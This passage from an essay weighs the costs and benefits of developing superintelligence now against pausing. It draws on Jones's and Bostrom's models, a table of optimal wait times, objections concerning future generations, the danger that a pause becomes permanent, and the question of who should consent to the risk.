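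Jones warns that his models leave out important options. Spending on safety might reduce the risk, and it might be best to delay AI until the risk is lower. His limits therefore apply to a choice between developing AI now and never developing it, as does the first calculation above. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses. In 2025 he corrected an error in his code and found that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

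### What is faster medicine worth?

The best case for building superintelligence is Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares it to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because a patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease. Everyone alive is in the patient's position, because without some great advance in medicine we will all die, most of us within a few decades.

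Bostrom assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. In the terms used earlier, *V* is 35. If superintelligence only raised the average from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%, still well above Musk's range.

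So far Bostrom is comparing launching now with never launching. He then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. His formula for the best wait in years is

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk now and *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks it. The present death rate is *m*₀, 2.5% a year, and *m*₁ is the much lower rate after a successful launch, about 0.07%. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

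| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once |
| 10% | launch at once | wait 8 months | wait 9.4 years |
| 50% | wait 7 months | wait 2.6 years | wait 3.9 years |
| 90% | wait 8 months | wait 1.3 years | wait 1.7 years |

At the top of Musk's range, even this argument for building superintelligence supports a pause, provided safety work cuts the risk by at least about 10% a year. "Yearly fall" means a share of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk down to 18%. If safety research makes very little progress, waiting leads to more deaths and barely reduces the risk.

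Bostrom's model probably overstates how many people would die during a short wait. He turns an average of 40 years left into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies about 0.75%. The current rate is lower because most people alive are still young, and it will rise as they age, perhaps to around 0.9% in ten years. Using 0.9% in his formula lengthens the eight-month wait to more than nine years. This correction is rough, but it shows how much the short waits depend on that one simplification.

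Other assumptions also change the answer. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the wait disappears again. Bostrom tries diminishing returns too, but to years of life rather than money, and with a much gentler curve than Jones's, where γ is 2. Diminishing returns lengthen the waits but don't overturn his general result.

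Bostrom thinks a pause would do the most good after someone has built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the actual system. If people could also choose the speed of development, he would often have them reach that point sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years.

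On this view, never pressing the button could be a worse mistake than pressing it today. On Musk's own timetable, the moment for a pause is only about five years away, so he can't leave it to later generations.

### Do future people count?

Bostrom's calculation covers only people now alive, which is surprising because his earlier work did much to draw attention to future generations. He says he left them out, along with stranger considerations such as whether we live in a simulation. He told critics online that he would not argue this was the right moral view overall, but wanted to see what it implied because it might be part of a more plausible view.

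Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), thinks this excuses Bostrom too easily. Readers may take the paper as advice to hurry, and Bostrom can answer that he was only following one assumption to its conclusion. Häggström adds that people alive today care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Many also want humanity to continue, and he doubts they would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

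One reader who commented on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the same reasoning would have justified every earlier generation in staking humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality, and that we might not be here if they had done so. Another questioned whether people care so much about the distant future, citing a survey in which most participants, asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Both could be right, since the first objection is about what people should value and the second is about what they do value.

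A pause looks much better if we count future people. If humanity could last for a million years, a ten-year delay would use up a hundred-thousandth of that time, so almost any reduction in the risk would justify it. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. But future people might also lose a great deal if we gave up advanced AI for ever, so concern for them can be a reason not to stop permanently.

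Jones finds that if AI brings infinite wealth but no medical advances, giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk towards zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because an enormous number of future people would live longer. The second result depends on the choice being now or never. If later generations could get the same medicine from a safer AI, taking a 90% risk today to get it for them would make no sense.

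People can think the present risk deserves more attention without settling the value of future people. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. In most of the cases he tries, spending at least 1% of national output a year on reducing AI risk is justified without counting future generations. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output to fight Covid, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

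### A pause that goes wrong

The calculations so far assume that a pause lowers the risk and then ends. Bostrom lists many ways it could fail to do either. Governments might exempt the military, moving AI into secret programmes with less oversight. Careful countries might stop while reckless ones carry on. Companies might keep improving chips and algorithms during the pause, and when it ended, make a sudden jump more dangerous than steady progress. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require surveillance that remains after the reason for it has gone.

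A pause might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to do it in a minute. When a pause was due to end, the dangers of restarting would be immediate and the benefits still some way off, so officials might extend it, and then do the same the next time. Countries agreed to pause commercial whaling from 1986 and to review the decision by 1990, and the pause is still in force. But the biologists who paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 agreed safety rules the next year and went back to work.

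The earlier calculation can include this danger. Let *s* be the chance that a pause becomes permanent, leaving people with ordinary life, worth 1. Ignoring the cost of the delay itself, a pause that cuts the risk from 20% to 10% is better than going ahead if

(1 − *s*) × 0.9*V* + *s* > 0.8*V*.

If abundance is twice as good as ordinary life, the pause is worth it as long as *s* is below 25%. If abundance is ten times as good, *s* must be below 12.5%. The limit keeps falling as *V* rises, but never below about 11%. So Musk could have argued that the better abundance would be, the more we would lose if a pause never ended, which is a better argument than the one he made. But to rule out a pause on these numbers, he would have to think that the chance of it never ending was more than one in nine, or that a pause would do little to make AI safer.

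The danger also depends on who is pausing. Bostrom thinks it is smallest when the leading lab pauses and uses up its own lead, because the pause ends once a rival catches up. The halts at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 were roughly of this kind and lasted weeks, so they were more likely to be too short than to become permanent. Bostrom sees a greater risk in a government moratorium, and a greater one still in a worldwide ban, which would leave nowhere for development to continue. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, he suggests, the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that their biggest computing centres were idle.

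A fixed end date wouldn't remove the danger, since governments can extend it. But people who pause too long can still change their minds, which they can't do after extinction. That is the best reason to prefer the risks of a pause to those of going ahead when nobody knows the odds.

### Who decides for everyone?

Musk said that "we probably shouldn't press it", but he didn't say who "we" were. A few people have already taken such a risk on everyone's behalf without asking the rest of the world. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström recounts that three of them looked into it, found it very unlikely, and wrote that more work on the question was highly desirable. The physicists were right, but their report didn't appear until 1946, after the test had gone ahead.

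People disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström thinks the present risk is well into double-digit percentages and far too high. He also warns against applying such a limit to each model separately, because if every new release carried a 2% chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

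People also have different amounts to gain. In Jones's models, poor people have more reason to gamble on AI than rich people, because extra consumption would do more for them. Bostrom adds that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy, who can wait for better odds. On wealth alone, Musk, the richest man in the world, should be among the most cautious people. Leaving the choice to whoever builds the AI could also mean taking too much risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that people who care mainly about their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks.

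Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Doctors need each patient's consent to an operation, but he doesn't ask for everyone's consent here, because giving eight billion people a veto would amount to banning superintelligence and most other large projects. He complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent at all, although Bostrom has replied to other critics that one can study the effects of a choice without saying who should make it.

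A majority could also get this wrong, and pressing the button would impose its decision on people who disagree. Someone dying of cancer might reasonably accept a 10% risk that a healthy 25-year-old would refuse, and a ban would overrule them. A permanent stop is therefore harder to justify than a pause of a year or two, which would deprive far fewer people of their chance of a cure. But the chance of a cure doesn't give the sick, or the head of an AI company, the right to take the risk for everyone else.
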